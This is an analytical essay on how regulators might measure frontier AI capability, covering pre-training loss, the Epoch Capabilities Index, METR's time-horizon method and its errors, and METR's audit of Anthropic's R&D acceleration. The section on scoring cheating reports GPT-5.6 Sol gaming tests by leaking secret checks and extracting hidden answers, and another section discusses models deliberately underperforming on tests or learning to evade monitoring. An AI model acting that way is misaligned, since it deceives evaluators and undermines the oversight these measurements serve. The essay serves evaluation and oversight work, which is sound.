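| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
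| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Ranking models by loss also fails slightly among Anthropic's recent models, because the August internal model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower index score.

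Over the whole period, lower loss still goes with higher capability in both families. In Kaplan's reading, loss puts a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A regulator could therefore use a very low loss as a reason to test a model, but shouldn't treat a high loss as a reason to skip testing.

Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses advances outside pre-training, such as chain-of-thought reasoning. He still supports using it, arguing that public tests keep saturating while perplexity has stayed informative since GPT-2. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when there is still time to act on the result. One METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, called perplexity much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

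Even in pre-training, equal falls in loss may not represent equal progress. Some text is unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.73 removes about a fifth of the avoidable loss, but if the floor is 0.70, the same fall removes half of it.

Using loss as a legal threshold would probably also make it less informative. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's argument that developers could raise their measured loss without weakening the final product, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training. Customers don't pay for low loss, so developers would lose little business by doing this. They could also start from a smaller pre-trained model and rely more on reinforcement learning, further weakening the link between loss and capability. An index of finished models is harder to game this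 way, since a developer would have to release a worse product or misreport its scores.

### Combining public scores

A single public test shows little about long-run progress. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong ones near 100% on an easy one, and developers often report different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. Ho and colleagues give the underlying equation:

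score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps the predicted score between 0 and 100%. The score is 50% when capability equals difficulty.

The equation can compare two models that never took the same test if other results link them, such as a third model's scores on both tests. For example, suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 1.0, a hard test has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 2. Model X gets 73% on the easy test, which puts its capability at 1.5. Model Z gets 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2.0, and 27% on the hard one, which puts the hard test's difficulty at 2.5. Model Y took only the hard test and got 50%, so its capability is also 2.5, one unit above X's.

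Ho and colleagues estimate all the model capabilities and benchmark difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They exclude models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these have too few links to the rest. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The public index rescales the results to more convenient numbers.

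The resulting scale uses no information about training compute or release dates, so it avoids the circularity of inferring compute from scores and then comparing the two. Ho and colleagues tested it against time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Capability on this scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, against a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. In their fit, a year of frontier progress multiplies the time horizon by 7.6.

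The index gives fairly narrow ranges. Epoch AI puts o3 at 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and says the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. The interval therefore covers less than three months of progress, whereas Epoch AI's best grade for a compute estimate spans a factor of nine, or about a year and a half of growth in training compute. The index also reflects changes that a count of training compute would miss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

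These intervals describe the model's average position, which can hide large differences between skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Two models with the same index score could also differ greatly in their ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a regulator who cares only about cyberattacks would need a test of that skill.

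The index also inherits any errors in the benchmarks, and many of its scores come from outside sources that didn't test every model in the same way. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is hard to estimate because few models do well on them yet. Their scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where a large difference in difficulty barely changes the predicted score. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overstates how hard these benchmarks are.

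### When the strongest models are unreleased

A public index can include a model only if someone publishes its scores. On Anthropic's own index, its November internal model scored 186.3, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, its best released model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecasting newsletter's analysis, reports that an earlier version of that index rose 15.5 points a year before the release of Opus 4.5 and 28.8 points a year after it. At those rates, the public frontier was three to five months behind Anthropic's internal model.

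The capability lead of OpenAI's internal models over its released ones is unknown. Its November model had a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, but Anthropic had no index score for it. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, so the difference in loss is weak evidence for the size of any difference in capability.

Anthropic's scores don't fill the gap in the public index, because Anthropic also uses private benchmarks and its scale is not directly comparable. For its own chart, Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public ones, which could explain part of the three-point difference between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. METR has charted index scores for some unreleased Anthropic models, but dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that METR was allowed to share almost none of the relevant data.

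## Testing capability directly, and the errors in the tests

An outsider who can run a model can test its capability by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes, rather than inferring capability from compute, loss or published scores. But the tester has to choose the tasks, the scoring rules and the software around the model, and these choices can change the result a great deal. For one model that METR tested in June 2026, how cheating was scored changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

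### From tasks to a time horizon

METR, for example, turns a model's passes and fails into a measure of capability called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Most people have some idea of what a programmer can do in three hours, so a time horizon is easier to interpret than a score of 60%, which means little to anyone who hasn't seen the questions.

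The first step is to choose the tasks. In January 2026, METR introduced its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check.

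METR then finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to finish the task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people take 2, 3 and 9 hours, the task's length is 3.8 hours, while the ordinary average would be 4.7. If nobody has finished the task, METR uses an estimate.

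Next, the testers connect the model to a scaffold, or harness, which is software that lets it use tools and see the results. They adjust the setup on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model on each task in the main set, typically six to eight times. Each run passes or fails. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

Finally, METR (2026) fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task:

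p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the human time for that task, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fits h and β to each model's results. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks. METR weights each task in a family of n by 1/√n, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

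The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours. The 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary page that takes its values from METR's data file. The two figures imply a β of about 0.6. On that curve, the model completes 93% of ten-minute tasks, 82% of one-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is the more useful figure for deciding whether to leave the model unsupervised, but assessing what it might occasionally achieve requires considering tasks much longer than the 50% horizon.

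METR published a newer round of evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. The 1.1 results are still useful for studying errors because METR has reanalysed them in several ways.

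### Too few tasks

A different set of tasks would have given a different score. If the tasks are independent, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) of a success rate p on n tasks is

SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For a model that completes 60% of 50 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or 6.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side, from 46% to 74%. With 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.2 points and the interval runs from 56% to 64%.

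Adding new tasks reduces the standard error of a measured success rate much more than rerunning the same tasks. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success on each task in the mixed third, one attempt at each of 50 tasks from the whole range gives a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. Eight attempts at each of those tasks reduce it to 6.0 points, while one attempt at each of 400 tasks takes the same number of runs and reduces it to 2.5.

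METR estimates the uncertainty in its time horizons by drawing random sets of task families, tasks and attempts from its own data, recalculating the horizon for each set, and reporting the range that covers 95% of the results. The ranges can be very wide. On METR's older suite, which had only 14 tasks that took between one and four hours (*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post), Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), said they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

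Adding tasks reduces this error but takes more resources. When METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubled the number that take eight hours or more, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

### Uncertain human times

METR fits its curve as if the human time for each task were exact, but those times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of the lengths it estimated without timing anyone are within a factor of 4. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

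Random errors in these times tend to inflate the measured horizons of the best models. The tasks with the longest listed times tend to be ones whose length METR overestimated, for the same reason that the top mark in an exam probably includes some luck. A model that completes them gets credit for harder tasks than it faced. METR's rough correction lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

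Timing more people would reduce the random error, but not a bias that all the timings share. The contractors start each task with little background knowledge, so they are probably slower than someone who works on a similar project every day. METR also ignores failed attempts when it calculates human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that accounting for them raises horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

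As with training costs, the trend is more reliable than the figure for any one model. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, but that is little help to a regulator who has to decide about one model.

### Broken tasks

Some tests mark correct work as wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, asks models to solve 500 real software problems and runs checks on each solution. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (82 problems, or 16% of the whole test) had checks that reject correct solutions. A model with perfect programming skill could therefore score as low as 84%, even if the other problems were sound.

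OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. It concluded that the test was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI counted faulty checks only in problems that models tended to fail, so its count is unlikely to show how many checks are lax enough to pass a wrong solution.

In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, which addressed errors in 42% of them. METR made changes on a similar scale for Time Horizon 1.1, dropping 15 of its 170 tasks and revising 53. Most of these tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that made cheating easy. METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mainly because of these revisions and the 73 tasks that it added.

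Faulty tasks bias the score, and adding more tasks doesn't reduce the bias if the same share of them are faulty. If a tenth of the tasks reject every correct answer, a model that can do 80% of all the tasks scores 72%, whether the test has 50 tasks or 50,000.

Small flaws matter most in tests of whether a model is highly reliable. METR's author points out that if 2% of the tasks are broken, no model can score above 98%, and the estimated 99% time horizon is zero for all of them. Measuring that horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

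### How to score cheating

A loophole can let a model pass a task without doing the work. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run on the same type of scaffold. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the secret checks. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

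METR calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest result is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks from which METR would have learned most about the model's limits, so it was not a neutral compromise. The top of the resulting interval is almost 900 times the bottom.

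Which rule is right depends on what the test is meant to measure, so more runs wouldn't settle it. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much legitimate work the model did. It may still understate what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success credits the model with programming it didn't do, but a regulator worried about hacking would want to know that a model can find and exploit hidden weaknesses in its test environment.

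Even after settling the question, a tester would have to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat. It considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. In this case, proxies were more useful than the direct measurement, and METR used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead of other models.

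### Fitting the curve

Two analysts can report different time horizons from the same passes and fails if they fit the curve differently. Until March 2026, METR's software scored each curve by how well it fitted, minus a penalty that grew with β², where β sets the curve's steepness. This made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model's horizon is longer than most of the tasks, so a shallower curve through its results on those tasks reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR described the penalty as a mistake, and correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

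Some defensible choices make a larger difference. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a human less than 15 minutes. When METR replaced those failures with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The failures had flattened the fitted curve of success rate against task length. Without them, the curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

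For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods that METR tried give 50% horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differ by a factor of about 2. METR compared the methods by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A version of the usual curve with the same β for every model predicted best. This test helps choose a method, but it can't show how a curve behaves at lengths where there are no tasks.

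The curve also assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, drops that assumption and finds that difficulty for AI systems barely changes across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator who treats every doubling as an equal step in capability would misjudge progress over that range.

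### Models that outgrow the test

A test provides little information about performance on tasks harder than those it includes. None of the tasks in version 1.1 takes more than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated.

If a model passes all ten of the longest tasks in a suite, its true success rate at that length is still quite uncertain, because a model with a true rate of only 74% would pass all ten about one time in 20. The results provide no direct evidence about tasks ten times as long. An analyst can extend the curve to estimate a horizon, but that estimate depends mostly on the curve's assumed shape.

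The same difficulty affects estimates of how long a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, puts the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra between 8 minutes and an hour. The range is this wide because the model came close to saturating the tasks.

Adding longer tasks raises this ceiling, but extra runs on the same tasks don't. Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. Timing three people on each of 20 tasks that take 100 hours would require 6,000 hours of skilled work, or about three years for one full-time employee. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow from 16 hours to more than 100 within a year.

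### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. On the same day, it scored 99.9% on another ARC Prize harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model works with.

Both scores can be correct. ARC Prize uses the standard harness for like-for-like comparisons between developers. The higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do with suitable tools. A tester has to decide which to measure, and anyone comparing scores has to check that they came from the same harness.

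Test software doesn't always affect results so much. When METR moved from its own software to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 289 minutes to 270, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, both well within the confidence intervals. But GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly worse on Inspect, and METR thinks its old scaffold got slightly better performance out of them.

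### Why low scores and high scores need different checks

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full capability. Weak elicitation can make a model seem less capable than it is, but not more capable. A model that completes a task without cheating has shown that it can do the task, while a model that fails may have failed because the testers gave it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too few tokens. Apart from random error, a low score is therefore a lower bound on capability. Repeating the test with the same poor setup only measures that bound more precisely.

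A model might also underperform deliberately if it recognises a test and expects a high score to lead to restrictions or retraining. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes one way to look for this. METR used AI to review the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote while working, and judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR further confidence in the measured capabilities.

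This check depends on the model's written reasoning being honest. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's bad behaviour was so easy to see. If a later model showed much less bad behaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection, which an ordinary pre-release test couldn't rule out.

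A high score can overstate capability, because a model that saw the answers in training may pass tasks it couldn't otherwise do. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left them out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones that accounted for most of the drop. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at this kind of task, which involves optimising a program or a model, and that a handful of tasks had a large effect on the result.

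That explanation seems plausible, but no one could have distinguished it from a leak using the scores alone. A high score shows that a model has an ability only if the testers have ruled out leaks and cheating, and a low score shows that it lacks the ability only if they have tried hard to elicit it.

### What the tasks represent

Even an error-free set of software tasks measures only how well models perform software tasks. METR's author reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. The November update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America.

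Records of real work can give quite different results from a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. METR had estimated from its tests that Opus 4.6, a model from eight months earlier, would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours.

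In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses internal data to estimate that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam concludes that METR's chart is badly misleading about current capabilities.

This is a good argument against using METR's chart to predict performance on real work, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly. METR's times come from people who are new to a project, and its tasks have clear goals that a program can check. An experienced researcher might finish in an hour what takes a contractor most of a day. Naam mentions an estimate that this difference could be as large as tenfold, which would leave a factor of three or four to be explained by messier goals and errors in the extrapolation.

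A regulator therefore has to decide what a test should represent before asking for more precision. If the concern is that AI will speed up AI research, OpenAI's records of actual research are more relevant than METR's tasks. But OpenAI chose the records and estimated the success rates itself, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement without access to the company's internal work.

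## What an audit adds to a developer's own figure

An auditor with inside access to a company can check figures that outsiders have to take on trust. For the result to be reliable, the auditor also has to establish that the records are authentic and complete, that the developer applied the right accounting boundary, and that another person could repeat the calculation. The auditor must also be independent enough to report an answer that the developer dislikes.

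### What the auditor has to establish

Authentic records are those that the developer's systems produced at the time and that nobody has altered since. If the auditor works from a spreadsheet the developer prepared for the audit, checking the arithmetic shows only that the developer added the figures correctly. A better check compares records that different systems keep for different purposes. The scheduler's log of a training run should agree with the training software's token count and, if the developer rents its chips, with the cloud provider's bill.

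Completeness is harder to establish, because a missing run leaves nothing in the log to examine. The auditor needs evidence from outside the log, such as electricity use. In the invented run from earlier, 8,000 H100 chips ran for 24 days. At about 1,450 watts per chip, including cooling, they could have used at most 6.7 gigawatt-hours. If the site's meter shows 10, a third of the energy needs another explanation. The explanation may be innocent, such as a service for customers running in the same building.

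Even authentic and complete logs can produce the wrong total if nobody checks which compute should be counted. The invented project used 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP for its final run, but its total under the European Commission's rules was 1.05 × 10^25. The first figure is accurate, but an auditor who confirmed it would have verified the wrong quantity. Two-thirds of the difference came from a teacher model writing synthetic text, which a company might well log as inference. The auditor therefore has to trace which jobs contributed to the model instead of relying on their labels.

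Simple mistakes may go unnoticed if nobody else can repeat the calculation, such as the earlier mix-up of 16-bit and 8-bit speeds, which doubles the total. A second person would probably notice this if the auditor recorded the inputs and each step. To repeat a capability measurement, the second person also needs the model itself, along with the tasks, prompts, scaffold and scoring rules.

An auditor who isn't independent may settle every doubtful question in the developer's favour. Each decision might be defensible, but together they would bias the result. If the auditor accepts five questionable exclusions, each worth 5% of the true total, the true total is a third higher than the audited one.

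### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much an audit can achieve in practice. It examined how fast the company's models were improving, rather than the compute total of any one model. The assessment was published on 5 November and covers work from 12 August to 29 October. METR staffed the project with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

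Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, and historical data on the efficiency of its training methods. thezvi, who quotes the report at length, also lists data on staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents, along with internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often and spent substantial time collecting and analysing data for the project.

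METR called this access unprecedented, but Anthropic refused a small number of requests because it considered the information too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics for the same reason. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely heavily on scores that Anthropic supplied. It describes its pipeline of information as "relatively narrow" (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

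METR's review is stronger on independence and analysis than on authenticity and completeness. METR could choose its own methods and question the people who produced the data, but it received limited information, which makes it hard to notice what is missing.

### How much faster capability was growing

METR measured capability with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The table shows how the 1.9 ratio changes with the data and the analysis.

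| Basis of the estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own figure, in the system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR's other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, possibly nearer 1.3x or 3x |

The 95% interval is narrower than the range across analysis choices because it is calculated as if one particular analysis were right. METR's overall judgement of 1.3x to 3x allows for more kinds of error, so it is the better range to use. Even 1.3x is an acceleration, but this evidence doesn't show whether the pace has at least doubled.

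METR considers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

METR also warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any comparison with it. For example, if the index rose 15 points a year in that period and 28.5 points a year afterwards, the recent pace would be 1.9 times the earlier one. But if 20 points a year would have been normal, the recent pace would be only about 1.4 times normal. More precise scores for the newest models would not remove this uncertainty, because it concerns the years METR used for comparison.

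The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. But METR notes that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates seem to have risen further very recently.

### Why training compute didn't explain it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute could still have contributed to progress. If it grows by the same factor every year, it adds roughly the same amount of capability every year, which can explain steady progress but not a doubling of the pace.

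In the simple model of capability described earlier, compute grew 4.5-fold a year and better methods supplied the rest of the progress. To double the pace through compute alone, a developer would have to increase its training compute about 60-fold a year on one set of the earlier figures and about 120-fold on the other. METR had Anthropic's compute data, where growth that large would have been hard to miss.

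For the same reason, an outsider who tracked only Anthropic's training compute would have missed the acceleration. Compute was growing steadily, so the model would have predicted about half the progress the index showed. Even a perfect audit of the compute total would not have corrected this error, which came from using compute as a proxy for capability.

METR is much less certain about what caused the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers rather than making important contributions on its own.

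Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures in informal Slack polls, reporting that they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's. The two figures can both be right. If AI does half the work on a project 12 times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

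The answers themselves may also be wrong. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers about AI tools in early 2026, they reported a median gain of between 1.4 and 2 times in the value of their work, and METR was sceptical of even that.

### What public models suggested

thezvi writes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump, with progress before and after it at the old rate. He had doubted this reading but considered it valid. He thinks the scores of unreleased models made it untenable.

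A single jump and a lasting acceleration look alike until there are enough later models to show the new slope. The Indian Express reports that the unreleased models METR included finished training between July and October 2026. Scores at the end of a short period strongly influence the estimated slope, so a few recent models can distinguish the two when older models can't. Infobae says the unreleased models are also why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7x in the Haiku 5.5 system card.

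The difference between 1.7x and 1.9x is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. Anthropic's published number was therefore a fair guide to METR's, and METR's main contribution was to test other explanations for the acceleration. Some outside forecasts differed more. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to thezvi.

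Other public indicators were even harder to interpret. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total would have grown faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if neither company had sped up.

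### Checking the developer's conclusions

An audit can also test what a developer concludes from its data. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

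In the second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August report with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Someone who read only the public report could have concluded that Anthropic was further from its threshold than it was.

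### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions.

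The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. The reliance is greater because much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outside experts might have reached a different conclusion if they had seen it. Without seeing it, they don't know how strong it is, so they can't count it as extra support for METR's estimate.

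METR's conclusion about bottlenecks deserves less weight than its growth estimate. The published case for the growth estimate rests mainly on the capability index, so readers can at least see how METR reached 1.9x. METR also reports no convincing sign that a shortage of data, compute or new methods would hold back progress over the next 12 months. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of those possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi, and METR says its view of them changed several times during the review.

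Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, accepted in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

This argument is serious, because a list of the methods that doubled a leading company's progress would be valuable to its competitors, but outsiders can't test it without seeing the list. Anthropic also had other interests in the outcome, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Rapid progress might attract investors and worry regulators, so it isn't clear whether the company had more to gain from reporting faster or slower progress.

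Redactions on this scale are not inevitable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. However, the report dealt with the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies, which may be easier to discuss without revealing how to build a better model.

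Checking and secrecy have long been in conflict in arms control. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year in 1963 to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections could provide assurance, but they could also be used for spying. The negotiators never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests, which most needed inspections.

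A regulator or a second auditor could read the full report in confidence and say whether it supports the conclusions. This would avoid both publishing the evidence and having everyone trust one auditor. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the report. McCandlish objects mainly to public disclosure, and that objection is much weaker if only a few people bound to secrecy read the report.

### A system for auditing compute

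METR's review took 11 weeks and depended on data that Anthropic chose to provide. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) proposes a routine system in which each company logs all the compute it uses. The system is meant to verify a slowdown in which companies move compute away from improving their models.

The log would record the chip-hours and chip type for every job. For a research job, it would also identify the owner, code and datasets, and link to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. When a model answers customers or staff, it would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the answers are later used in training.

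The company would convert the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs by purpose using AI and human reviewers. Research that improves both safety and capability would count as capability work, which makes it harder to relabel one as the other. The company would then publish each purpose's share, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify the shares.

In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that isn't slowing down, 64% of compute goes to capability research and another 2% to serving customers in ways that feed back into training. Serving customers in ways that don't feed back takes 19%, and the rest goes to safeguards and other research or sits idle. With a slowdown, the first two uses would fall from a combined 66% to 20%.

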